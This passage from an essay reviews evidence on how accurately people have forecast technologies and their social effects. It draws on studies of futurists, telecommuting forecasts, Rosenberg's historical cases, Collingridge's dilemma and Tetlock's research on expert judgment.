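| Natural resources | 25 | 40% |
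| Technology | 128 | 37% |
| Energy | 32 | 31% |
| Environment | 24 | 30% |
| Economy | 91 | 18% |

Forecasts about the economy were clearly the worst. Forecasts about population did about as well as forecasts about technology, even though births and migration are social, so a subject isn't hard to predict just because it involves people. Population changes slowly, and most of the people who will be adults in 20 years are already alive, while an economy can go into recession within months. The forecasting method may also account for part of the gap, because more than half of the economic forecasts came from imagined scenarios, which did worse than trends across all subjects combined.

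Mullins found that expert forecasts succeeded 17% of the time, against 21% for a random guess. However, all but one of those forecasts came from a 1964 RAND report, and some of that report's predictions described things that already existed, such as a light rocket weapon for soldiers. Mullins's evaluation for Open Philanthropy is also the one that misjudged the deep-space antennas. The difference between 17% and 21% is small enough to be chance, but Mullins went too far in concluding that every method beat guessing, since failing to prove that the experts were worse than a guess doesn't show that they were better.

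Apreda, Bonaccorsi and colleagues (2019), in *Expert forecast and realized outcomes in technology foresight*, compared experts' predictions about medical devices with what the industry had achieved five years later. Some technologies that the experts expected did not arrive, and others arrived that they had not expected. A hit rate would not count the second kind of error. Apreda and colleagues attribute both errors to the experts' habits of thought and motives, and in particular to their failure to keep thinking in terms of functions. A specialist in needles, for instance, may forecast better needles when the useful question is how doctors will measure blood sugar.

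### The dispute over futurists

Two writers have come to nearly opposite conclusions about the accuracy of people who forecast for a living or are famous for it. In *The track record of futurists seems fine*, Holden Karnofsky reported on predictions that the science fiction writers Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein made at least 30 years ahead. Among the predictions that his scorers at the firm Arb Research could resolve, 44% of Asimov's were correct, 47% of Clarke's and 32% of Heinlein's. Karnofsky called Asimov impressive, Heinlein bad and Clarke somewhere in between. He thought the group "mediocre" but far from hopeless, given how casually they had made the predictions.

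Dan Luu, a software engineer and blogger, checked the futurists on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that all of them had poor records. He rated the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7% accurate, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10%. Others, including Alvin Toffler, had been too vague to score properly. For contrast, he also scored people he remembered as good forecasters, including the programmer Steve Yegge at 50% and the economist Bryan Caplan at 100%.

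Both men started from a list that someone else had made, so neither could have picked his futurists to get the answer he wanted. But the science fiction writers were already famous and had no need to shock anyone in their essays, whereas people get onto a list of futurists by making striking predictions, which usually fail. Luu admits that his contrast cases are less reliable because he chose them from memory.

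They also counted differently, because Arb left ambiguous predictions out of the percentage. If we count them all as failures, Asimov's score falls to 35%, Clarke's to 40% and Heinlein's to 28%, still several times higher than Luu's figures. So ambiguity explains only a little of the disagreement, and the rest must come from the choice of people and how strictly the scorers read each prediction.

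Estimates of Kurzweil's accuracy can depend heavily on how close a prediction must come to count as correct. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited him with 86% accuracy, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct". Luu checked the Wikipedia list that Diamandis had cited and put the figure at 7%. Karnofsky describes two other checks, both of predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999. About as many of the predictions for 2009 were true as false, while false predictions for 2019 outnumbered true ones by almost three to one.

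Scorers who follow the same rules can still disagree. In Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, an AI model extracted predictions from one of Asimov's newspaper articles and scored them by much the same method as Arb. Of the ten predictions that matched Arb's, seven got the same score. With that much disagreement, a difference of a few points between two futurists doesn't show that one was more accurate.

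Luu and Karnofsky also had different aims. Karnofsky had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and critics had told him that long-range predictions always fail. To answer them, he only needed to show that thoughtful people sometimes foresee surprising things, and a hit rate of 40–50% on difficult predictions supports that claim. Luu wanted to know which methods to trust. *Dan Luu Futurist Prediction Methods and Accuracy*, a forum post that introduces his essay, presents his results as evidence against long-range forecasts that some philanthropists rely on.

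Luu's explanation of why futurists fail is more useful than his percentages. He thinks the worst forecasters applied one big idea to everything, knew little about each subject and never examined their old mistakes. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year. He predicted that within ten years they would gain more than a year per year, which would let them keep postponing death. The true rate was about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, and it was not accelerating. Kurzweil postponed the predicted date as it approached.

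Caplan has a perfect score because he bets against other people's extreme predictions. Like forecasting "no tornado" every time, this is a good way to be right, but it rarely helps anyone predict what will change.

### Technology against effects

Arb sorted its predictions by whether they were about what technology could do, how it would interact with the economy, or how it would interact with culture. The last two groups are close to what we have called effect forecasts. Karnofsky published the results for all predictions and for the technology ones alone, so we can find the combined results for the other two groups by subtraction.

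| Writer | Correct about technology | Correct about economy and culture |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |
| All three | 110 of 216 (51%) | 61 of 173 (35%) |

All three writers did worse on effects, as Wise's Americans had. If the predictions were independent, chance would produce a total gap this wide only about once in 500 tries. They aren't quite independent, because most came from Clarke and one mistaken belief can make several predictions wrong. The two groups of predictions may also differ in difficulty. But counting the ambiguous predictions as failures still leaves a gap of 42% to 31%, so the result doesn't depend on how Arb treated them.

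In an early post, *Futurism's Track Record*, Muehlhauser reported the same impression from wide reading. He wrote that futurists tended to be fairly accurate about what would be feasible and too optimistic about when, but that they, like everyone else, showed little ability to predict long-term social consequences. He said a systematic survey would be expensive.

Some expert forecasts have been more accurate. In 1981 researchers described 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would occur within 30 years and nine would not. Kott and Perconti report that 13 of the 18 predictions had proved correct by 2011. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twenty. Mental health care is a social institution, so this is some evidence that experts can foresee changes in their own profession. A long-running project called TechCast asks experts when a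 technology will reach 30% adoption in rich countries. Its ten-year forecasts were typically off by one to three years, which is a good record on adoption, though it comes from the project's own checks.

The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction* reports that about 80% of the predictions in H. G. Wells's *Anticipations*, from 1901, were at least partly right. Wells foresaw motorways and a continuous city from Boston to Washington, and the second is an impressive forecast of technology's effects. Pew Research Center's *32 years ago, experts foresaw much of today's digital world* describes another success, an early-1980s study of home information services such as teletext. Both cases get attention because they look prescient, and "at least partly right" is an easy standard to meet, so they can show that good forecasts of technology's effects exist but not that they are common.

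The evidence therefore gives fairly good support to the claim that people forecast a technology's effects less accurately than the technology itself. Wise and Arb both found this gap, though they studied different people in different decades, but neither sample was large or varied enough to show how big the gap usually is. Forecasts of the technology itself still failed about half the time in Albright's and Arb's samples, and did well mainly in computing, where there was a steady trend to follow.

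The evidence that *experts* are especially bad at forecasting effects is much weaker. Wise found them about as good as other people, and none of the later studies compared experts with the public on social effects. Most of those studies did not score forecasts of effects, and Kott and Perconti deliberately avoided doing so because they thought market and political conditions would confuse the result. AI forecasting also pays less attention to effects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of methods for predicting AI with broadly human abilities, reports that most of these methods predict what the systems will be able to do, and few directly predict their deployment or how society will change.

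## Why are social effects harder to forecast than the technology?

The Americans whose forecasts Wise studied and the science fiction writers whom Arb scored all predicted machines better than they predicted the machines' social effects. Much of the reason is that social effects depend on more things happening. A forecast that batteries will halve in price depends only on the price, but a forecast that cheap batteries will clean up city air also depends on people buying electric cars, cities building chargers, power stations burning less coal, and drivers not responding by driving twice as far.

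### Many steps have to go right

Suppose a social effect depends on five steps, and each has an 80% chance of going as expected if the earlier ones have. The chance that all five do is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With ten steps it is about 11%. Because each step is likely, it is easy to feel sure of a forecast that probably won't come true.

The same multiplication determines how large an effect will be. A well-documented case is the forecast that *telecommuting*, working from home over a telephone or computer link, would reduce driving. Tal's *Overestimation Reduction in Forecasting Telecommuting as a TDM Policy* compares 13 American estimates of the saving, published between 1969 and 2002. (TDM is travel demand management, meaning policies to reduce driving.) The comparison uses a chain of ten questions based on the work of transport researcher Patricia Mokhtarian. How many people have jobs they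 could do from home? How many of them want to, and how many will? How often will they do it, and for how long? How far did they drive to work, and what share of all driving was that? Do they make extra trips on their days at home? Do they move further from the office? Do other drivers fill the space they leave on the road?

Technology determines only the share of workers who could work from home, and the effect on driving can be much smaller. Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of workers could work from home, half of them want to, and half of those who want to actually do, one day in five. Then 2% of workers are at home on a given day. If commuting is a quarter of all driving, total driving falls by 0.5%, or less if people move further from work.

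Tal broke down 12 of the forecasts in this way. All 12 estimated how many people could work from home, but only four estimated how many wanted to. Only one, in 1998, calculated whether other drivers would fill the emptier roads. The earliest, a 1969 report by the US National Academy of Engineering, based its range on one guess made in "extreme optimism" and another half as large.

Estimates of how much driving telecommuting saves shrank as modellers answered more of the questions. Tal had no measurements of the actual savings, so we can't tell from this trend whether the last estimates were right. But answering most of the questions that the early modellers left out could only lower the estimates.

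Multiplying the chances of each step can also mislead. The 80% in the first example is the chance of a step *given that the earlier ones went right*, which people often forget when they multiply. Once employees want to work from home and their employers have agreed, for example, the chance that they find a desk is close to 100%. A sceptic can make almost any forecast look very unlikely by splitting it into enough steps and lowering the chance of each one a little.

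An effect may also come about in several ways. The early-1980s study of home information services predicted that by 1998 teletext and videotex, which sent text to televisions or special terminals, would be fairly common in American homes, and that people would use them for messages, shopping and finding information. Videotex failed, but Pew Research Center points out that about a quarter of Americans were online in 1998, doing much the same things. If three independent routes to an effect each have a 33% chance, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps along one route is therefore a good way to check a forecast that depends on that route, but it is a poor reason to dismiss an effect that many people want and many companies are trying to bring about.

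### Users find other uses

The economist Nathan Rosenberg, in *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, argued that people often fail to foresee what an invention is for, even after it works. One of his clearest cases is radio. Guglielmo Marconi expected to sell it to steamship companies, newspapers and navies, which needed to send private messages where nobody could lay a wire. When others first proposed public broadcasting, a future leader of the industry could think of only one regular use for it, the Sunday sermon, because that was the only time one person regularly addressed a mass audience. In 1915 the chief engineer of the New York Telephone Company still thought the wireless telephone would mainly serve places that wires couldn't reach. David Sarnoff, an immigrant from Russia with little schooling, pictured news and music in every household, and after the First World War his company,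 RCA, made that the main use of radio. Many people had earlier made the opposite mistake about the telephone, expecting it to carry concerts.

Marconi understood the equipment, but he saw it as the answer to the problem he had built it to solve. Rosenberg found the same habit elsewhere. In the 1830s and 1840s, people saw railways as feeders for canals, useful where the ground was too rough to dig them. Howard Aiken, who built some of the first computers, said in 1956 that it would be an amazing coincidence if a machine designed to solve differential equations also suited a department store's billing.

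The main use of a technology determines which effects are worth forecasting. Marconi thought of radio as a way to send messages between ship and shore. Someone who shared that view would have predicted safer shipping but, even with careful analysis, would have missed the effects on advertising, popular music and politics, which came from broadcasting.

Rosenberg calls his evidence "anecdotal" and says he deliberately picked many of the century's most important innovations. An invention is more likely to become important if people find many uses for it, so his cases probably exaggerate how often people use inventions in ways the inventor didn't intend. They are still useful to forecasters, because the important inventions matter most to them.

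### Old habits survive beside new ones

People have expected telecommunication to replace travel since at least 1879, when letters and articles in the London press speculated that the telephone would make meetings in person unnecessary. Geels and Smit's *Failed technology futures* (2000) is a survey of past forecasts about information technology and traffic, from which they drew seven pitfalls. Van der Duin (2004), in *Mind the gap*, summarises the seven. Evidence that other researchers collected on telecommuting and shopping illustrates each one:

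1. Forecasters reflect the worries of their time. Studies of telecommuting multiplied after the oil crisis of the 1970s, when saving fuel was urgent. By 1994 its promoters were talking about clean-air laws and families with two careers.
2. A sudden turn in the technology changes people's picture of the future. Home computers began to sell well in the late 1970s. In 1980 the futurist Alvin Toffler predicted that the home would become "a central unit in the society of tomorrow", according to Route Fifty's *50 years of bold predictions about remote work* (2020).
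3. Forecasters expect the new technology to replace the old one. Americans made 20% more telephone calls per person in 2004 than in 1984, and most households had gained internet access. Over roughly the same period, the average driver's yearly mileage rose by 34%.
4. They assume that people have a fixed set of activities, which the technology then takes over. But someone who saves an hour by shopping online may spend it driving to see a friend.
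5. They think about the function of an activity and forget that people enjoy it. People also go to shopping malls to meet friends, to get out of the house or to walk for exercise.
6. They expect society to absorb the technology without trouble. Jack Nilles, who promoted telecommuting from the early 1970s, told Government Executive (2015) that technology had never been what held it back, and that changes in the culture of organisations and their managers mattered far more.
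7. They promise large gains to society that later prove unrealistic. In 1971 AT&T expected all Americans to be working from home by 1990.

The figures on calls and driving come from Mokhtarian (2020), *Wenn die Telekommunikation den Verkehr so gut ersetzen kann*, a German translation of an article she published in 2009. They don't rule out that telecommunication saved some travel, because Americans might have driven even more without it. Her list of twelve mechanisms is better evidence. Five explain why a call often can't replace a trip, and seven explain how communication creates travel. For example, airlines can sell cheap seats online, drivers can work by telephone in a traffic jam, and people who need to visit the office only twice a week can live further away. She also gives four reasons to expect some substitution, one of which is that a call sometimes does replace a trip.

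Several of these mistakes were avoidable at the time. In 1994 Steve Steinberg wrote in Wired that telecommuting would not catch on because most employees believed they had to be seen at work to be promoted. His forecast, which is recorded in Elon University's database, held for a quarter of a century. Then the COVID-19 pandemic sent millions of office workers home within weeks, with much the same laptops and software they had used the month before. This supports Nilles's view that the obstacle had been social. It also shows why the date was so hard to forecast, since no one studying computers or offices could have known when employers would suddenly have to allow remote work.

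Salomon argues in *Technological change and social forecasting* that forecasters emphasised the changing technology and underestimated the social conditions that decide whether people adopt it, and that the idea's appeal and various interests also pushed their estimates up.

### Gains wait for other changes

Electric dynamos came into commercial use in the early 1880s, but according to Rosenberg the electrification of factories did not noticeably raise productivity growth until the 1920s. The delay came from the need to redesign factories. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove the machines through belts and long overhead shafts, so the machines had to stand where the shafts ran. An owner who replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor gained little. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor, which let managers arrange the floor to suit the work. That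 required a new layout, often a new building, and years of learning how to run the redesigned factory.

*The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, compares the electrification of factories with the spread of computers. Rosenberg draws on it to explain which industries adopted electric power first. Early in the twentieth century, the main adopters were industries building their first plants, such as tobacco, fabricated metals and electrical machinery itself. Older industries waited for their existing factories to wear out. A quarter of American factories used electric power in 1910, and three-quarters did in 1930. Someone who predicted in 1890 that electricity would transform manufacturing would have been right, but would have looked wrong for about thirty years.

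An invention's effects may also depend on another invention. Bell Labs' patent lawyers at first declined to patent the laser because light had never mattered to the telephone business. The laser was indeed no use for telephone calls until somebody made glass fibre clear enough to carry its light over long distances. The best transatlantic cable of 1966 carried 138 conversations at once, and the first fibre-optic one, in 1988, carried 40,000.

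Rosenberg used the history of electricity to make his own forecast. In the mid-1990s, many economists wondered why computers had not raised American productivity. He replied that the computer age, counted from the microprocessor, was only 25 years old and that its great economic benefits might still lie ahead. Productivity growth then roughly doubled for about a decade, so he was right at least for that period.

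This argument can excuse any failed forecast, because a promoter can always say that society isn't ready yet. It is somewhat convincing when the forecaster can name what is missing and estimate when it will arrive. David could do this for old factories, because factory buildings wear out at a fairly predictable rate.

### People react to the technology and to the forecast

The effect of an invention on society depends on what people do about it, whereas a battery's price doesn't depend on whether the public likes batteries. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, in a published reply to Rosenberg, named resistance as a source of uncertainty that Rosenberg had not mentioned. People who stand to lose from an invention, or who disapprove of it, often fight it, as governments did when they regained control over the internet. Mokyr also thought that technology and institutions shape each other, so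 predicting a society's technology requires predicting its institutions.

People also react to forecasts. The sociologist Robert K. Merton described the best-known form in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). Depositors at a sound bank hear a rumour that it is about to fail, so they all withdraw their money and the bank fails. In a 1936 essay, Merton described the opposite. Karl Marx predicted that workers would grow steadily poorer. Socialists who spread this prediction encouraged workers to organise, and the unions slowed or stopped the predicted decline.

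Patrick van der Duin gives a modern example in his thesis, *Qualitative futures research for innovation* (2006). In 1972 the Club of Rome, an international group of scientists, officials and business people, published a report warning of overpopulation and shortages if current trends continued. Van der Duin says that the worst had not happened by 2000, partly because the report alarmed politicians into acting. This explanation is doubtful because the report's main projection put the collapse in the twenty-first century, so the world's survival in 2000 didn't contradict it. The explanation is also convenient, since anyone whose predicted disaster doesn't happen can claim to have prevented it.

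A better test compares people who heeded a forecast with people who ignored it. In the 1990s programmers warned that many computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because they stored years as two digits. American and British organisations spent heavily on repairs, while Italy, for example, prepared much less, but little went wrong in any of these countries. Part of the warning was probably exaggerated, although Italians also benefited from software that foreign companies had already corrected.

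### Mass use has different effects from early use

Mulder's *Technology & the Future*, a course reader for engineering students in Delft, traces four rounds of effects from the contraceptive pill. The pill gave women a more reliable and convenient method than the condom. This led to greater sexual freedom, which led to more venereal disease, which eventually persuaded many people to use condoms again. The pill was not the only cause, since other things also changed sexual behaviour in the 1960s. But a trial on early users could have measured whether the pill prevented pregnancy and still missed the later effects. A woman's risk of infection depended on how many partners other people had and whether they used condoms, which changed only after millions of women took the pill.

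Telecommuting is also hard to forecast because its effect on traffic depends on how many people do it. The first person in a city to work from home saves one car journey, and the traffic stays as it was. If a hundred thousand people do it, the roads clear, and drivers who used to avoid the rush hour come back. A pilot project is too small to detect this return, and nine of the 12 forecasts in Tal's breakdown did not account for it.

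Wide use of a technology can reverse its benefit. Mulder's example is nuclear weapons, which made the first country to build them more secure but made the world less safe once other countries had them. A forecaster who multiplies the benefit to one early adopter by the expected number of adopters will get the wrong answer whenever one person's use of the technology affects others, as is true of most technologies with large social effects.

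### People change how they judge an effect

In the decades after the Second World War, planners built high-rise blocks and new towns, which they forecast would meet people's physical needs efficiently. They were largely right, but by the 1960s critics despised such housing for isolating people from one another. Mulder presents this as part of a wider change of view. The big think tanks of the 1950s had accepted job losses as a necessary part of progress and hardly asked whether a new technology was desirable. In the next decade, people began to ask who paid for a technology and who benefited. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962), a book about the damage done by pesticides, influenced them particularly strongly.

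A forecaster in 1950 who wrote that a chemical works would bring a valley prosperity and some smoke could be right about both and still look foolish in 1970, because readers had come to care more about the smoke. Forecasts that a technology will "improve" life are the most vulnerable to such changes in values. A forecast of the number of jobs and the tonnes of soot could still be scored, even if people's views of soot had changed.

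The problem that a technology is meant to solve can also shrink before the technology is ready. DuPont first intended its fibre Kevlar to reinforce car tyres. During its development, steel wire proved to have fewer drawbacks than experts had thought, and cars got smaller, which reduced their need for high-performance tyres. Van der Duin, Trott and Ortt (2024), in *Failed technology management*, call the failure to consider this "future technology myopia". Their example is the flying car as a cure for traffic jams. Automated driving good enough for a flying car could probably relieve the jams on the ground first.

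### Why capability is easier to forecast

Few of these problems apply to forecasts of a machine's cost or speed. A forecaster can measure one quantity the same way every year and extend the trend. Buyers nearly always prefer the cheaper or faster product, so competing firms keep making their products cheaper and faster. According to McGraw-Hill surveys that Rosenberg cites, about 80% of research and development spending goes to improving existing products, which helps sustain these trends.

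People's reactions to a forecast of a technology's capabilities can make the forecast more accurate. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at regular intervals. Chip companies came to use his forecast as a timetable, and each planned its next product on the assumption that its rivals would keep up. A whole industry rarely works to make a forecast of social effects come true, and people often work to prevent the predicted effects.

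Forecasts of a technology's capabilities can be as bad as any others when there is no trend to extend. In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences judged gas turbines impractical for aircraft because they would weigh 15 pounds per horsepower. Within a year the British were running one that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower. The committee had no series of earlier turbines to extrapolate from, so it relied on its understanding of the engineering, and its estimate was almost 40 times too high.

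Forecasters also extend trends that then stop. *The future is not what it used to be* (Kay, 1999) reviews Kahn and Wiener's 1967 list of expected innovations. They predicted giant supersonic jets and personal flying platforms because transport had advanced so quickly in the preceding decades. Most people crossed the Atlantic by ship in 1939 and could fly across in six hours by 1969, but the flight still took six hours in 1999. Computing was Kahn and Wiener's best subject, and they were right that its cost would fall. But they expected people to use terminals connected to a huge central machine, and did not foresee that cheaper computing would lead people to own personal computers.

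Some social quantities, such as population, also have steady trends, but most effects of a new technology have no trend yet because they haven't happened. Rosenberg concludes that social change is "not something that can be extrapolated out of a piece of hardware".

Barlow was right that cheap communication would spread, but he skipped most of the steps between its spread and the end of government control. He saw how governments first reacted, in 1996, and assumed they would not find a better response. He expected newcomers to use the network for conversation, as he and his friends did, but many came to shop and bank. He treated cyberspace as a replacement for the old world, although its users kept their homes, jobs and bank accounts in the old one. He assumed that the ethics of a small community would work for billions of strangers. Some of the most important complementary inventions, such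 as software that locates a user, helped his opponents. He also did not allow for a change in values. Many people who shared his dislike of censorship in 1996 later wanted platforms to remove abuse and keep children out.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn coined the term "cultural lag" for the period in which a society has a new technology but has not yet adjusted to it. David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, described the difficulty this creates for governments in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). As van der Duin and colleagues quote him, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, the technology has become part of the economy and people's habits, and changing it is expensive, difficult and slow.

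Cars illustrate this dilemma. In 1899, when cars were still rare, a few city ordinances could have settled where people drove and what their exhausts emitted, but nobody foresaw smog. By the time smog was impossible to ignore, tens of millions of families had arranged their homes and jobs around driving. Forecasts of social effects are therefore most useful early, when they are least accurate.

Collingridge's dilemma is a tendency, though, and both halves of it have exceptions. Governments can sometimes correct a mature technology without undoing it. From 1975, American car makers fitted catalytic converters, which removed much of the pollution from exhaust and left the suburbs as they were. Changing tens of millions of vehicles was expensive, but much cheaper than rebuilding the cities would have been.

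It is also possible to learn about some effects early. The US Congress set up an Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 for this purpose, and closed it in 1995 to save money. Telecommuting offers more direct evidence. Tal found that the forecasts came down well before many people were working from home. Surveys and small trials had already answered most of the questions about who wanted to do it and how often. In 1996, the year Barlow declared cyberspace independent of the physical world, Mokhtarian was already questioning common beliefs about how telecommunications would affect transport and geography in *The information highway*.

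Surveys of this kind are better at finding the limits of an effect than at finding effects no one has thought of, such as smog. Even when people raise doubts early, officials can find them hard to use. Several researchers in the 1970s said that telecommunication would not relieve traffic, but they had no data to calculate how far it would fall short. The optimists could produce a figure by multiplying the number of commuters by the share who might stay at home. Tal concluded that the earliest numbers for a new policy of this kind will almost inevitably be too high, and advised policymakers to pay more attention to forecasts without numbers.

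## Does expertise or forecasting skill help?

Wise found that specialists in a technology were no better at forecasting than anyone else. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has studied a similar question about experts on world politics since the 1980s. His data are better because he asked for probabilities and then waited for the outcomes.

### Political experts

Tetlock recruited 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. By 2003 they had given him more than 80,000 probability estimates, and he published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). A typical question offered three outcomes, such as whether a country's economic growth over the next five years would speed up, slow down or stay about the same. Muehlhauser notes that each expert answered questions about four countries, two inside their field and two outside it. This let Tetlock compare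 a specialist on a country with an equally educated person who knew it mainly from the news.

*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024), by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, describes earlier findings that specialists struggled to forecast better than outsiders, or better than a baseline that assumed leaders, policies and economies would change as often as they usually do. The specialists were also overconfident. Events they called impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15% of the time, and more than a quarter of the events they called certain didn't happen.

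People often summarise the book as showing that experts did no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. The economist and journalist Tim Harford (2026) writes in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that the experts were "barely more predictive" than the chimps. Tetlock and colleagues say the book didn't show that experts were as bad as chimps. The experts easily beat Berkeley undergraduates who had read only a short briefing on each country. The chimp looks good partly because giving every outcome the same chance avoids confident mistakes, but such forecasts give no one a reason to prepare for one outcome over another.

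Some experts consistently forecast better than others, and the difference was in how they thought. Tetlock used Isaiah Berlin's labels "hedgehogs" for experts who explain most things with one big idea and "foxes" for those who draw on many ideas, distrust grand theories and change their minds more readily. Foxes were better calibrated and better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Hedgehogs did worst on long-term forecasts in their own fields, probably because they knew enough to find support for whatever their theory predicted. Whether an expert was on the left or the right mattered much less. But even the foxes were less accurate than statistical models that extrapolated from each country's recent past.

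The worst of the futurists whom Luu scored were hedgehogs too, and so was Barlow when he wrote the Declaration.

Tetlock also found that the experts the media consulted most were more overconfident than their lesser-known colleagues. Television producers may prefer guests who sound sure, or fame may make people surer of themselves. The correlation doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but either way the public hears more from the worse forecasters.

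### Forecasts 25 years ahead

A few of Tetlock's questions had horizons of 10 and 25 years, and he and his colleagues could not score the last of them until 2022. In 1988 and 1997 he asked how likely various countries were to declare that they had nuclear weapons and prove it with at least one verifiable test. In 1997 he also asked which countries' borders would change. Tetlock and his colleagues chose these subjects because nuclear status and borders change rarely and for reasons that scholars partly understand.

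*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a companion article, scores forecasters on how well they rank risks. For nuclear forecasts, the score is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a country that later went nuclear than to one that didn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the 25-year nuclear forecasts, specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89. The specialists' lead grew as the horizon lengthened. They had no lead on border questions, which both groups found harder.

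These are excellent scores for forecasts a quarter of a century ahead, but the questions were fairly easy. Tetlock and colleagues note that nobody needed to be a genius to see that Pakistan and North Korea were greater risks than Ireland or Iceland. The samples were small, the forecasters had little time to think, and anyone with postgraduate training who saw the topic as central to their work counted as an expert. The size of the specialists' lead also depended on how events turned out. It would have been larger if Iran had acquired the bomb before 2022 and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

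Even so, this is the best evidence that expertise can help over decades. A country that wants a nuclear bomb needs uranium, enrichment plants or reactors, and years of work, so a specialist can see most of the steps coming. In 1996 nobody could list the steps by which the internet would change politics.

### Social scientists and social trends

If knowing about society helps people forecast it, social scientists should forecast social trends accurately. The Forecasting Collaborative, an international group of researchers, tested this in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (2023). It gave teams of social scientists several years of monthly data on subjects such as life satisfaction, political polarization, the mood of social media posts, and racial and gender bias, and each team forecast the next 12 months, beginning in May 2020. The first round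 had 86 teams, and a second round six months later had 120 teams using newer data.

On average, the social scientists were no more accurate than simple statistical models. One model predicted the historical average, another predicted no change and a third extended the trend in a straight line. The scientists also did no better than the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public. Teams did better if they had expertise in the subject, had members from several disciplines, used simple models and relied on past data.

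The COVID-19 pandemic made the year unusual, but the simple models were tested on the same year. The task was also much easier than forecasting a new technology's effects, because the quantities were already being measured and the horizon was only a year.

Hutcherson and colleagues (2023) tested less formal forecasts in *On the accuracy, media representation, and public perception of psychological scientists' judgments of societal change*. They collected 719 statements that psychologists had made in the media early in the pandemic about how people and society would change, many of them outside the speaker's own field. They then asked 717 scientists and 394 other Americans to predict whether things such as loneliness or violent crime would go up or down. The scientists did about as well as chance and no better than the others. The public still expected psychologists to predict social change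 better than most other scientists.

### Who makes forecasts, and which ones people hear

Someone who knows a technology well may know little about the society that will use it. Inventors, the people most often asked about a new technology, can judge what it will soon be able to do. But its effects depend on employers, courts, voters and families, which engineers usually understand no better than laypeople do. The results above fit this explanation. Expertise helped in the Forecasting Collaborative when it was about the specific trend being forecast, and it helped with nuclear weapons, where the technology and the politics belong to one field of study. None of these studies compared engineers with social scientists on the effects of a new technology, though, so they support the explanation only indirectly.

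People also prefer confident advisers. In an experiment reported in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (Radzevick and Moore, 2011), volunteers earned money by guessing people's weights from photographs. In each round they could buy advice from one of several advisers, seeing how sure each adviser was but not the estimate itself. The surest advisers sold the most advice, so advisers claimed more certainty as the rounds went on. Buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong before, but confidence mattered more to them. Buyers of long-range forecasts can rarely check an adviser's record, so they have even less reason to avoid the overconfident ones. Denrell and Fang's finding about extreme forecasts adds to the problem, since the occasional person who correctly predicts an extreme event becomes famous for it.

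Many forecasters also have something to gain from a particular answer. The clearest evidence comes from transport, where *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2005) compared forecast and actual use of 210 projects in 14 countries. Rail passenger forecasts were too high in nine cases out of ten, and on average they were about double the real number. Road forecasts also had large errors, but in both directions, and actual traffic was on average slightly higher than forecast. The difficulty of forecasting would affect both kinds, so the likeliest reason for the difference is that rail promoters had to compete harder for public money, and high passenger forecasts helped them win it. These were adoption forecasts, which can be checked within a few years of opening. Forecasts of vague social effects are harder to check, so their promoters run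 much less risk of being caught exaggerating.

Forecasters can have interests other than money. Tetlock and colleagues expected experts on nuclear proliferation to exaggerate its risk, because a greater danger makes their field more important. They also expected sensible experts to hold back, because too many false alarms ruin a field's credibility. Barlow wanted to defeat a law, and AT&T, which expected all Americans to be working from home by 1990, sold telephone calls. Having an interest doesn't necessarily make a forecast wrong. Cairncross also needed to sell books in the 1990s, and her forecasts held up better than most.

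### What improves accuracy

Averaging several people's forecasts is the easiest way to improve accuracy. Suppose one person gives an event a 90% chance, another gives it 30%, and it doesn't happen. Their Brier scores, which are their squared errors, are 0.81 and 0.09, for an average of 0.45. The average of their forecasts is 60%, which scores 0.36. The average forecast never scores worse than the forecasters do on average, and it scores better whenever they disagree, because squaring penalizes large errors disproportionately.

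Averaging forecasts does not cancel out errors that everyone shares. Most of the technology experts in Pew's 2004 survey expected a devastating attack on the network within ten years, and a larger sample of similar experts would have expected it too. The choice of forecasters also matters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in a contest between AI systems and people, the combined forecast of the ten best AI systems nearly matched that of professional forecasters, while the combined forecast of all 274 systems did far worse.

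Training improves forecasts a little. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence agency ran from 2011 to 2015. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that less than an hour of training improved forecasters' Brier scores in the tournament by 6% to 11%, compared with no training. The training taught them, among other things, to start from how often similar events had happened before. The team also identified its best 2% of forecasters as "superforecasters", many of whom stayed near the top in later years. They were not mainly specialists in the subjects of the questions. However, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, found that subject experts in a tournament on risks to humanity were about as accurate as superforecasters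 on 38 short-term questions.

Breaking a question into parts helps if people combine the parts correctly. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who sees a 1% chance of nuclear war each year. Some people conclude that the chance over a century is also 1%, and others add up the years and get 100%. If the years are independent, the right calculation is

1 − (1 − 0.01)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

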